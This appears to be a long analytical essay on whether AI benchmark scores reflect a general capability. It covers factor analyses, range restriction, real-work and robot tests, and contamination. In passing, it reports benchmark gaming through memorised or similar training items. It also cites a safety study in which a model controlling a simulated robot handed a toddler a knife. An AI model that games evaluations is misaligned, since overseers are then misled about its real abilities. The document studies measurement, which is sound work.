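In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer divided 2019 to 2025 into four periods by how developers were building models. For each period, he ran a separate principal component analysis on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school-level word problems, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
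|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest when every laboratory was training larger models on more data, and weakened when laboratories began to specialize in reasoning, tools and code. The last row is the weakest evidence for this, although it seems to fit the explanation best. Krakauer calls that result descriptive, because four models are too few for parallel analysis of four benchmarks.

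A sample of four models produces large correlations by chance. Among *n* models, two unrelated tests have an average squared correlation of 1/(n − 1), which is one third when *n* is 4. With four unrelated benchmarks, correlations of this size give a first component that explains, on average, at least half of the variance. Krakauer also scrambled the scores of the seven models in the third period, and in 5 percent of the scrambled tables the first component explained more than 64 percent of the variance. Values that high are more common with four models.

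The 64 percent could therefore come from benchmarks with nothing in common, or from a strong general factor that happens not to appear in these four models' scores. The average correlation in the last period was 0.43. With four models, the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of −0.91 to 0.98 for a single correlation of that size.

The earlier decline has somewhat better support. When Krakauer added a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the second period and 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. Parallel analysis kept one factor in both periods. However, the models' average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent. As scores approach the maximum, models have less room to differ, so correlations can weaken even without specialization.

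Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of a partial trade-off between skills, where gains in one come with losses in another.

Most of that average correlation comes from the arithmetic. The first component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. A model above zero on one benchmark must therefore be below zero on others. If the remainders are equally variable across the five benchmarks, their average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what he found.

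The positively correlated pairs are more informative because they go against this pressure. Competition mathematics and the science questions correlated at 0.59, and school-level word problems and programming at 0.53. These pairs may share something beyond the general factor, although 19 models is a small sample for deciding what it is.

When DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, entered Krakauer's sample, the direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer emphasizes this turn and describes it as a change in what general intelligence means for these models. But the component's weights before and after are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. The turn also depends largely on one model, since removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the component by 5.6 degrees.

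### Release date and real progress

Zhu used newer models, from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. Each entry in the sample is a configuration, meaning one model at one reasoning or effort setting. Of the 421 configurations that met the inclusion rules, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve, which Zhu calls the economic benchmarks, imitate paid work, such as carrying out a bank's procedures or producing professional documents.

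All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance (the variance the three factors explained together). This differs from Krakauer's shares of total variance. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the first factor.

To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed how far each model was above or below it. If two benchmarks correlate at *r*, and their correlations with release date are *a* and *b*, their correlation after this adjustment is

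r′ = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, their correlation adjusted for release date is (0.79 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.59. If release date were the only thing they had in common, their correlation would be 0.49 before the adjustment and zero after it.

In Zhu's data, the adjustment lowered the first factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small increase to a very large fall. The drop of 14.9 points narrowly missed the 15-point threshold Zhu had set before the analysis. This near miss matters less than the width of the interval, especially since Zhu later found that the threshold rested on a misreading of Kearns's results.

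The size of the drop also depends on how the analyst counts models. It was 24.1 points with one row for each underlying model. In the 58 cases with known computing power, it was 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone and 9.3 after adjusting for both date and computing power. These differences suggest that the share is an unstable measure in samples this small.

Krakauer's adjustment for date had a similar effect, lowering the average correlation among five benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of total variance from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations stayed positive. In both studies, one factor still passed parallel analysis after the adjustment, so the common factor reflects more than the difference between old and new models.

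The part that goes with date reflects real improvement, not noise, because later models have newer training data, better algorithms and more training after the first stage. Spearman faced the same issue when he adjusted for age among the younger village children. An older child may really be better at telling pitches apart. The adjustment compares each child with others of the same age, without implying that the improvement with age isn't real.

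Adjusted and unadjusted scores therefore suit different purposes. A researcher measuring progress since 2023 should use unadjusted scores, because removing the trend would remove the progress being measured. The adjusted correlations are more relevant to a company choosing among models released in the same month.

### Why one factor can pass and several predict better

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one number does, hiding one benchmark at a time and splitting the 96 configurations into five groups. Using four of the groups, Zhu estimated factors from the other eleven benchmarks and learned how they related to the hidden one, then predicted the hidden scores in the fifth group. Zhu repeated this for each group, so the prediction for every configuration used estimates made without that configuration.

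A simple average of the other eleven scores explained 77 percent of the variance in the four economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81 percent. Using three factors reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the average squared error fell by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055).

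This is consistent with the finding of one factor, because the two tests have different standards. In parallel analysis, a second factor counts only if it explains more variance in the whole table than it would in random data. In a prediction test, extra information only has to reduce the error, and even a small but consistent improvement is detectable because both prediction methods are tested on the same models. A minor skill shared by a few benchmarks could therefore improve predictions without counting as a second factor in parallel analysis.

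Error fell by 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. The gain levels off at four, which is also the number with the best BIC. Both results suggest that Zhu's benchmarks contain more than one useful dimension, although parallel analysis indicated otherwise.

These results do not show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, because the average gain was slightly larger, at 0.048, for the other eight benchmarks. Zhu also left related tests in place when hiding one. For example, a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is easier to predict when its score on Terminal-Bench Hard, which contains similar tasks, is available. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks together.

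Using several factors helped two methods that fit straight-line relationships but hurt two that use decision trees, where using three factors raised the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. A decision tree sorts models into groups, such as those above and below some value of a factor, and predicts the same score for every model in a group. Approximating a smooth relationship this way takes many small groups, and 96 configurations are too few to fill them well. Adding inputs also gives the tree more ways to split the data, some of which fit only chance patterns.

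The tree methods did worse than the better linear method even when they had only the average to work with. Their failure is probably due to the weakness of trees in a small sample rather than evidence that a single number is enough. But Zhu did not specify in the plan which method would decide the matter, so the case for several factors is less secure than the narrow interval suggests.

### Why studies arrive at different counts

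Kearns's parallel analysis suggested five factors, or six after he adjusted for size, while the same procedure gave Zhu and Krakauer one. Burnell and colleagues chose three. Zhu cites a 2026 study in which Maimon and colleagues found eight factors among 44 benchmarks, partly by using Kaiser's rule. These counts don't conflict, because each depends on the models and the tests, as the ADeLe Team argued, and also on the rule for keeping factors.

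Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, admits much smaller factors in a large suite. An eigenvalue of 1 is 25 percent of the variance among four benchmarks but only 2.3 percent among 44. For parallel analysis, the number of models matters more. With 96 configurations, the first eigenvalue of random data could reach 1.79, whereas with several thousand it would stay close to 1. A small factor that parallel analysis would miss in Zhu's sample could therefore easily pass in Kearns's.

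The choice of tests limits what an analyst can find. A skill covered by only one test cannot form a factor, because at least two tests must share a factor. Several of Kearns's 19 tasks involve keeping track of objects or events, and those tasks formed a group. Krakauer's four benchmarks contained no such group. Burnham's small "Claude" component appeared in a collection with several benchmarks each for agentic tasks and advanced mathematics.

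The mix of models can matter just as much. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of entries, but so many are near-copies that they represent far fewer independent cases. When Zhu kept only the best configuration of each underlying model, the sample shrank from 96 to 89, and the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. Removing these seven near-duplicates changed that share more than adjusting for release date had.

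### What correlations can settle

Gould's point that different factors can describe the same correlations holds even when analysts agree on the number of factors. If *L* contains the loadings and *F* the models' factor scores, then for any transformation *T* that can be undone,

L · F = (L · T) · (T⁻¹ · F)

Different sets of factors can predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Suppose one analyst gives a model 6 for mathematics and 4 for programming, while another gives it 5 for overall ability and 2 for the difference between mathematics and programming. Each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so no set of scores can show that one analyst has found the real abilities and the other has not.

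Names for factors need similar caution. After adjusting for date, Zhu found that all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one of three factors, and described that factor as agentic and close to real work. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks did. The third factor also correlated with the first at 0.67 and with the second at 0.72, so the three were far from separate.

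Correlations can rule out some claims about what benchmarks measure. Hardy and colleagues' data strongly contradict the claim that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability. The common element also can't be only model size or only release date, because substantial positive correlations remain after adjusting for either. Zhu's extra factors improved predictions, which makes it hard to defend the claim that one number captures everything the scores have in common.

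The common element could have more than one cause. In both of Burnham's worlds, the deep and the contingent, newer and larger models would be better at nearly everything. Adjusting for date removes this shared trend in either world, but the remaining correlations could come from one broad ability or from laboratories that were better than their rivals at many things at once.

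## Whether index scores predict performance outside the suite

If one underlying ability governs a model's scores, as in Burnham's deep world, the model should also do well at tasks that are outside the suite and that no laboratory trained it for. To check this, evaluators must compare the scores with an external criterion, an outcome outside the suite such as the quality of paid work. Psychologists have long used job performance as a criterion for mental tests, and the problems they encountered also affect comparisons of AI models.

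### Mental tests and job performance

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reconsidered the evidence and estimated it at 0.31. By the first estimate, general mental ability accounts for 26 percent of the variance in job performance, and by the second, 10 percent. Even the lower correlation is useful to an employer, because at 0.30, about 67 percent of people in the top fifth of test scores perform above average, compared with 33 percent in the bottom fifth.

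The two estimates differ mainly because of range restriction. Employers can rate only the people they hire. If they hire mostly high scorers, the test scores of their staff vary less than those of the applicants, and the correlation among staff is lower than it would be if everyone had got the job. Psychologists correct for this with a formula:

r′ = kr / √(1 + r²(k² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation in the group studied, *r*′ is the estimate for the group of interest, and *k* is the spread of scores in the group of interest divided by the spread in the group studied. If applicants' scores vary 1.8 times as widely as employees' scores, a correlation of 0.31 among employees becomes 0.51 among applicants.

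Most studies of hiring do not report *k*, so earlier reviewers had estimated it from the studies that did and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues objected that in most of the other studies, researchers had tested people already in the job. Employers had usually chosen these people without the test, so their scores varied nearly as widely as those of applicants. A large correction for these studies made the correlation too high. Other psychologists replied that making no correction is also a mistake, because employees are still a selected group. In a later review of studies from this century, Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation at only 0.22.

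The choice of criterion can matter more than the correction. In 1998 Vinchur and colleagues reviewed research on salespeople and found that general mental ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.04 with sales. A psychologist who had only the ratings would have thought that general mental ability predicted sales.

### Range restriction among leading models

A buyer who compares only the best AI models faces the same restriction. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, 5 points more than its predecessor, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first. These scores are close together compared with the range from early models to current ones.

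The formula also works with *k* below 1. If an index correlates at 0.9 with some measure of useful work across all models, and the leading models vary a fifth as much as the whole group, the expected correlation among the leaders is 0.38. If they vary a tenth as much, it is 0.20. The index could therefore be an excellent guide to progress over several years but hardly help a buyer choose between this month's models.

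Range restriction does not excuse every weak result, though. The correction formula assumes that the same straight line relates scores to outcomes at every level, and that outcomes scatter equally around it. Both assumptions may fail if the newest models differ in kind from older ones, for instance because developers trained them differently. A corrected correlation also does not help a buyer who is choosing only among the top-scoring models.

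### Studies of real work

METR ran one of the best-known productivity trials in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most of them used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but tasks took 19 percent longer with it, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. These models did well on programming benchmarks, so their scores would not have led anyone to expect a slowdown.

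METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the result had probably changed. Programmers from the first trial now needed about 18 percent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits needed 4 percent less time, and that interval also included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks where AI helped most were therefore likely to be missing, just as rejected applicants are missing from studies of employees.

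Testing whether better models lead to better work requires a trial with more than one generation of tools. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models. People finished their tasks about 8 percent faster for each year of model progress. The speedup was larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps. This supports the claim that improvement in general-purpose models carries over to paid work, since few of the tasks resemble benchmark questions. But 8 percent a year is small compared with the rise in benchmark scores over the same period, and much of a person's time on a task goes into things the model does not do.

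Experts can also judge work that a model produces without human help. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in the ECI, asks models to fix reported bugs in software projects and accepts any change that passes automatic tests. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers of some of these projects reviewed changes that had passed. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The benchmark had therefore overstated how much usable work the models did. It may still have ranked the models correctly, but the overall rejection rate is not enough to tell.

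GPT-5 scored very differently on two work-based benchmarks from autumn 2025. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in 44 occupations compare a model's output with a professional's on tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in 38.8 percent of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 complete projects from freelance platforms, including animations, architectural designs and games, and graders decide whether a client would accept the result. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent of these projects, and the best system tested succeeded on 2.5 percent.

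The projects were longer than the GDPval tasks, needed more kinds of software and had a stricter standard of success, so both percentages can be right. Neither is a general rate at which AI can do paid work. It is also hard to tell from the early Remote Labor Index results whether general capability predicts performance on freelance work, because every system scored close to zero, so there was almost no variation to predict. GDPval results soon changed, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9 percent of comparisons.

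Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval is wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because most income from advanced AI will come from a few of them. Their newer benchmark has tasks in eleven fields, such as chip design, finance, law and materials science, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent in early November 2026. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it poor at software engineering.

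The overall result is close to that of the Intelligence Index, which ranks Astra second, but a software company that relied on either total could choose the wrong model. The selection of fields also limits what GDPx can show about generality. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced models to be most valuable, and developers are probably also working hardest to improve models in those fields. A test of whether ability extends beyond those fields would include some of the work GDPx leaves out.

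### When the criterion is part of the index

Epoch AI includes GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so they cannot serve as independent checks on it. An index will correlate with its own components even if they are unrelated to each other. For an equally weighted average of *k* unrelated tests, the correlation with any one of them is 1/√k, or 0.33 for nine tests and 0.13 for 59. Analysts can avoid this problem by recalculating the index without the work-based benchmark they are comparing it with, as Zhu did when hiding one benchmark at a time.

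In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed its version of GDPval from the Intelligence Index and added FrontierCode 2.0. This gives the index a better test of programming work, but evaluators can no longer use FrontierCode 2.0 as an independent check on the index.

Revenue would be a more independent criterion. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that each extra ECI point at the frontier brings in a certain amount of revenue, but only as something researchers might hope to find. It also reports survey evidence that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. Revenue would also be an imperfect measure, since it depends on price, marketing and the number of customers as well as on what a model can do.

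### Controlling a simulated humanoid

None of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index involves a robot, so robot control is a good test of whether index scores predict performance outside the suite. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports on ten simulated tasks in which language models controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a washing machine.

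Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, where the lighting, layout and details such as the melody were different. A complete success earned 100 points and partial progress earned fewer. In an earlier test, Artificial Analysis had given some of the same models a robot arm.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
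|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the Intelligence Index | 2nd | 1st | 6th at best |
| Robot arm score | 79 | 75 | 78 |
| Humanoid score | 71.0 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| Humanoid successes in 100 attempts | 61 | 43 | 41 |

The two leading models on the general index also took the first two places with the humanoid, which is consistent with general capability, but their order was reversed and the gap was large. If the attempts are treated as independent, the difference of 18 successes has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 32. Partial credit did not create the gap, because both models averaged about 25 points on failed attempts.

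Sol's results are harder to explain by general capability alone. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Gemini 4 Neon third on the index, and Sol was behind that model, Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5. Yet Sol had only two fewer successes than Fable with the humanoid and scored higher than Fable with the robot arm. Both OpenAI models did better with robots, relative to Fable, than their general scores would suggest. This resembles the small "Claude" component that Burnham found in benchmark scores, in which models from one company shared a pattern of strengths.

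The results also varied widely between tasks, which an average hides. In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and Astra was perfect at the piano, the abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, and none put a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails cannot help rank them, so only the remaining tasks help test whether the index predicts robot control.

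Another robot test matched the index more closely. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which Claude Opus 5.5 came first, followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The October version of the Intelligence Index had them in the same order, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time, since four models can finish in 24 orders. However, the top two scores were close, at 76.28 and 75.99 percent. All four models were better than a specialized robot system at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at actions such as opening doors and pouring.

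In one failure in this contest, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It could lift the pot properly with both arms once instructed to hold the handles. The equipment around a model also affected the results. Without feedback on how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent and the average attempt took 58 minutes instead of 33. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team likewise found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. A robot score therefore measures a model together with its controls, and the same model may score very differently with different controls.

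Robot control is also becoming less unusual for language models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the first two places on its index of robot systems, ahead of any system designed for robots. Its measure of relative capability grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold in the previous year. A modest general improvement could have produced such a jump. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, it completes the task 54 percent of the time. But developers may also have started training their models for robots, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

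One harder test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public on November 28 and has ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea and coffee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on its physical manipulation, according to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between what models write and what they do, in this case on safe behaviour. It tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, once as written descriptions and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs with the robot. Failures in these tests often occurred because the models did not understand their surroundings. The researchers designed the situations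 to bring out failures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. The results still show that a good score on a written version of a task can be a poor guide to how a model performs the same task when controlling a robot.

### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, models have gone far beyond their benchmarks. Solving an open problem is strong evidence of an ability that extends beyond the test, because there is no known proof to memorize. High scores on most mathematics benchmarks are weaker evidence, since the questions have known answers and the scores could come from familiarity with similar questions.

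In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The next day, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That August, Epoch AI had described AI's mathematical insights so far as the sort that people regularly have, a description that no longer fits.

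These discoveries justify reading high mathematics scores as evidence of more than performance on the benchmark. Someone who refused to infer anything beyond the scores would have had no reason to expect the discoveries. But a few famous proofs cannot show how often a model would solve an open problem chosen at random, because the public seldom hears about the problems that models try and fail to solve.

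Index scores also cannot rank models by their performance outside the suite. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics benchmarks, yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude. That outcome also depended on who chose the problem, how much computing power they used and how they guided the work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

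The inference from mathematics to general capability is weaker still. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward correct reasoning automatically and train models on enormous numbers of problems. Few jobs offer such a clear signal of success. In the same month as the proof, the leading language models could not load a washing machine in a simulator. People who favour a profile of abilities would expect this contrast. A defender of general capability can answer that the laundry task requires fine hand control, which is not an intellectual skill, but must then say in advance which other tasks general capability covers.

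### Training in one domain and testing in others

Researchers have also begun to train models in one domain and measure the effect on their performance in others. Gains in the other domains suggest that the domains share an ability, while a lack of gains suggests that they rely on separate abilities.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 problems in six domains and used them to train models with reinforcement learning. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other domains. They got much better at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when they trained on those domains.

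This pattern fits neither a single general ability nor fully separate abilities. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because pretraining data contains far more mathematics, code and science than logic puzzles or tables. Training in a related domain may then help a model use what it already learned. If so, how general a model's gains are depends on its training data, and an index made mostly of mathematics, code and science would make those gains look more general than they are.

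The training method also affects whether gains in mathematics carry over to other domains. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. The version trained with reinforcement learning generally kept or improved its performance in other domains, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse in them. A single experiment therefore cannot settle whether mathematical ability is general, because the answer may change with the training method.

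In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by having it play a simplified form of poker against itself. Its results improved by about 9 percent on mathematics and 8 percent on general reasoning, although it had practised neither. The researchers attribute the gains to habits useful in both poker and the tests, such as working through cases and weighing probabilities. Those habits could be a general ability or a few skills that poker and mathematics share.

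Liu and colleagues' poker player may also have improved at mathematics partly because training led it to use methods it already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a model's answers at random, and its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. The random rewards could not have taught it any mathematics, but they seem to have made it use a problem-solving method it had acquired in pretraining. The effect was large in Qwen models and mostly absent in two other families. The poker player was also a Qwen model, so some of its improvement could have the same cause. Later experiments need to exclude this effect, and a comparison with random rewards in several model families would help.

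A lack of transfer is also hard to interpret. Psychologists have trained people on short-term memory tasks for weeks, and reviews have found clear gains on similar tasks but no convincing gains in general reasoning. Few supporters of *g* gave up the theory as a result. They concluded that the training had improved a narrow skill without changing general ability. Defenders of a general capability in machines can say the same when training on a narrow set of tasks doesn't improve performance on others. But if they count every gain on other tasks as support and dismiss every failure, the experiments no longer test their view.

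These experiments used small open models, because outsiders cannot retrain the leading ones. The 2026 evidence on leading models is indirect. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and the models' scores have risen even though developers are unlikely to have trained on the game. Models also write large programs in rarely used programming languages nearly as well as in common ones. Both results are better explained by some shared reasoning ability than by training that improves one domain at a time. But a computer can check the answers to both tasks, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how far the gains extend to work that is harder to verify.

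## Whether the same score means the same thing for every model

A benchmark score can rise without any rise in ability, as it did when random rewards improved a model's mathematics results without teaching it any mathematics. Comparing models by their scores therefore requires measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers of equal ability have the same expected score whatever group they belong to:

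E(score | ability, group) = E(score | ability)

In human testing, the groups might be native and non-native speakers of the test's language. For AI benchmarks, they might be models from different developers, older and newer models, or people and machines. Invariance doesn't require every group to have the same average score, since one group may really be more able. It also differs from dependence among items, which is how questions relate to one another.

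### Questions a model has already seen

Suppose two models each answer unfamiliar questions correctly 60 percent of the time, and both take a benchmark of 100 questions. One saw 20 of the questions in training and remembers the answers. It gets those 20 right and 60 percent of the other 80, for an expected score of 68. The other model's expected score is 60, although the two are equally able.

If a model has success rate *p* on unfamiliar questions and has memorized a share *c* of the benchmark, its expected score is p + c(1 − p). Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores most, because they would otherwise have got more of the memorized questions wrong. The last column below converts the gain into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for a single benchmark with a slope of 0.1.

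| Success on unfamiliar questions | Expected score after seeing a fifth of the items | Apparent gain in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 6.1 points |
| 60% | 68% | 3.5 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2.5 points |

A model may answer a benchmark question without having seen that exact question or having the general ability the benchmark is meant to test. Melanie Mitchell describes this as "approximate retrieval" in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a 2025 conference talk. The model works out the answer from similar questions in its training data.

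One check is to compare results on old and new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a perfect score on the original benchmark but 39 percent on a version built from 20 flaws from June to August 2026. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 percent to 11.5 percent. Contamination may explain part of these drops, but the new questions may also be harder, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Astra was well ahead on both versions, so the comparison gives more reason to doubt the level of the scores than the order of the two models.

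### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bug fixes, had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

The second fault makes the first one worse. If a test accepts only the original programmers' fix, a model that has memorized that fix will pass, while a model that writes a different correct fix will fail. The first model would then score higher and look more skilled, even if the two were equally good at programming.

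Many evaluators now keep their questions private. Artificial Analysis added private test sets to its Intelligence Index soon after GPT-6 Astra's launch. It said they would prevent gaming, and by version 5 they made up most of the index. Private questions keep models from memorizing the answers, but a developer who knows what kind of task a benchmark contains can still write thousands of similar ones for training. A model trained on those tasks is better prepared for the benchmark than an equally capable model that wasn't.

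### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 1904 many German scientists believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out correct answers with his hoof even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression, so his correct answers were evidence of a different ability from the one people credited him with.

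Mitchell wants AI evaluators to run controls like Pfungst's. With Martha Lewis, she examined a 2023 claim that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or surpassed people at analogies. In one of the original problems, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *pqrs* in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell wrote variants that used an invented alphabet, with some letters out of order or symbols in place of letters. People solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. So equal scores on the original problems did not mean equal skill at analogies. These models are now several generations old, so the result supports the method more than it supports any claim about current models.

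Mitchell's group also asked models to explain their answers to simple puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the test-taker applies the rule to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. Mitchell found that some of the models' stated rules fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. A wrong explanation doesn't prove that a model used the wrong rule, since it might solve a puzzle one way and describe it another.

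The newer *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used 400 grid puzzles and gave each model five further tasks on the same rule for each puzzle: write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual format, and two open models solved fewer. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five further tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its score in the usual format.

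Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated tasks 85 percent of the time would pass all five only 44 percent of the time. But someone who has grasped a rule should usually pass all five, so the failures should be related. Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly. The ranking of the models also changed, with Kimi K2.5 scoring lowest in the usual format but not on the combined test. Models with the same score in the usual format can therefore differ in how well they have grasped the rule.

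On 50 new puzzles, the five models passed all the further tasks only 1 to 8 percent of the time. They may have struggled because the puzzles were unfamiliar, but the researchers also thought these puzzles were harder than the originals. Most of the models ran at low effort, and no formal study measured how well people would do. The leading models of November 2026 solve 98.5 percent of such puzzles in the usual format, but that alone doesn't show how they would do on the other five tasks.

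### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the grid puzzles in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A chess program that has studied millions of games may beat a person who has played fifty, but the person may learn a new game much faster.

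ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs Chollet's tests, quotes his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His full formula is long, but its core for a single task is a ratio:

efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from anything the system has prepared for. Priors are the knowledge the system started with, and experience is the practice it has had since. If two systems become equally skilled at the same new game, but one needed a tenth of the priors and experience, it is ten times as efficient.

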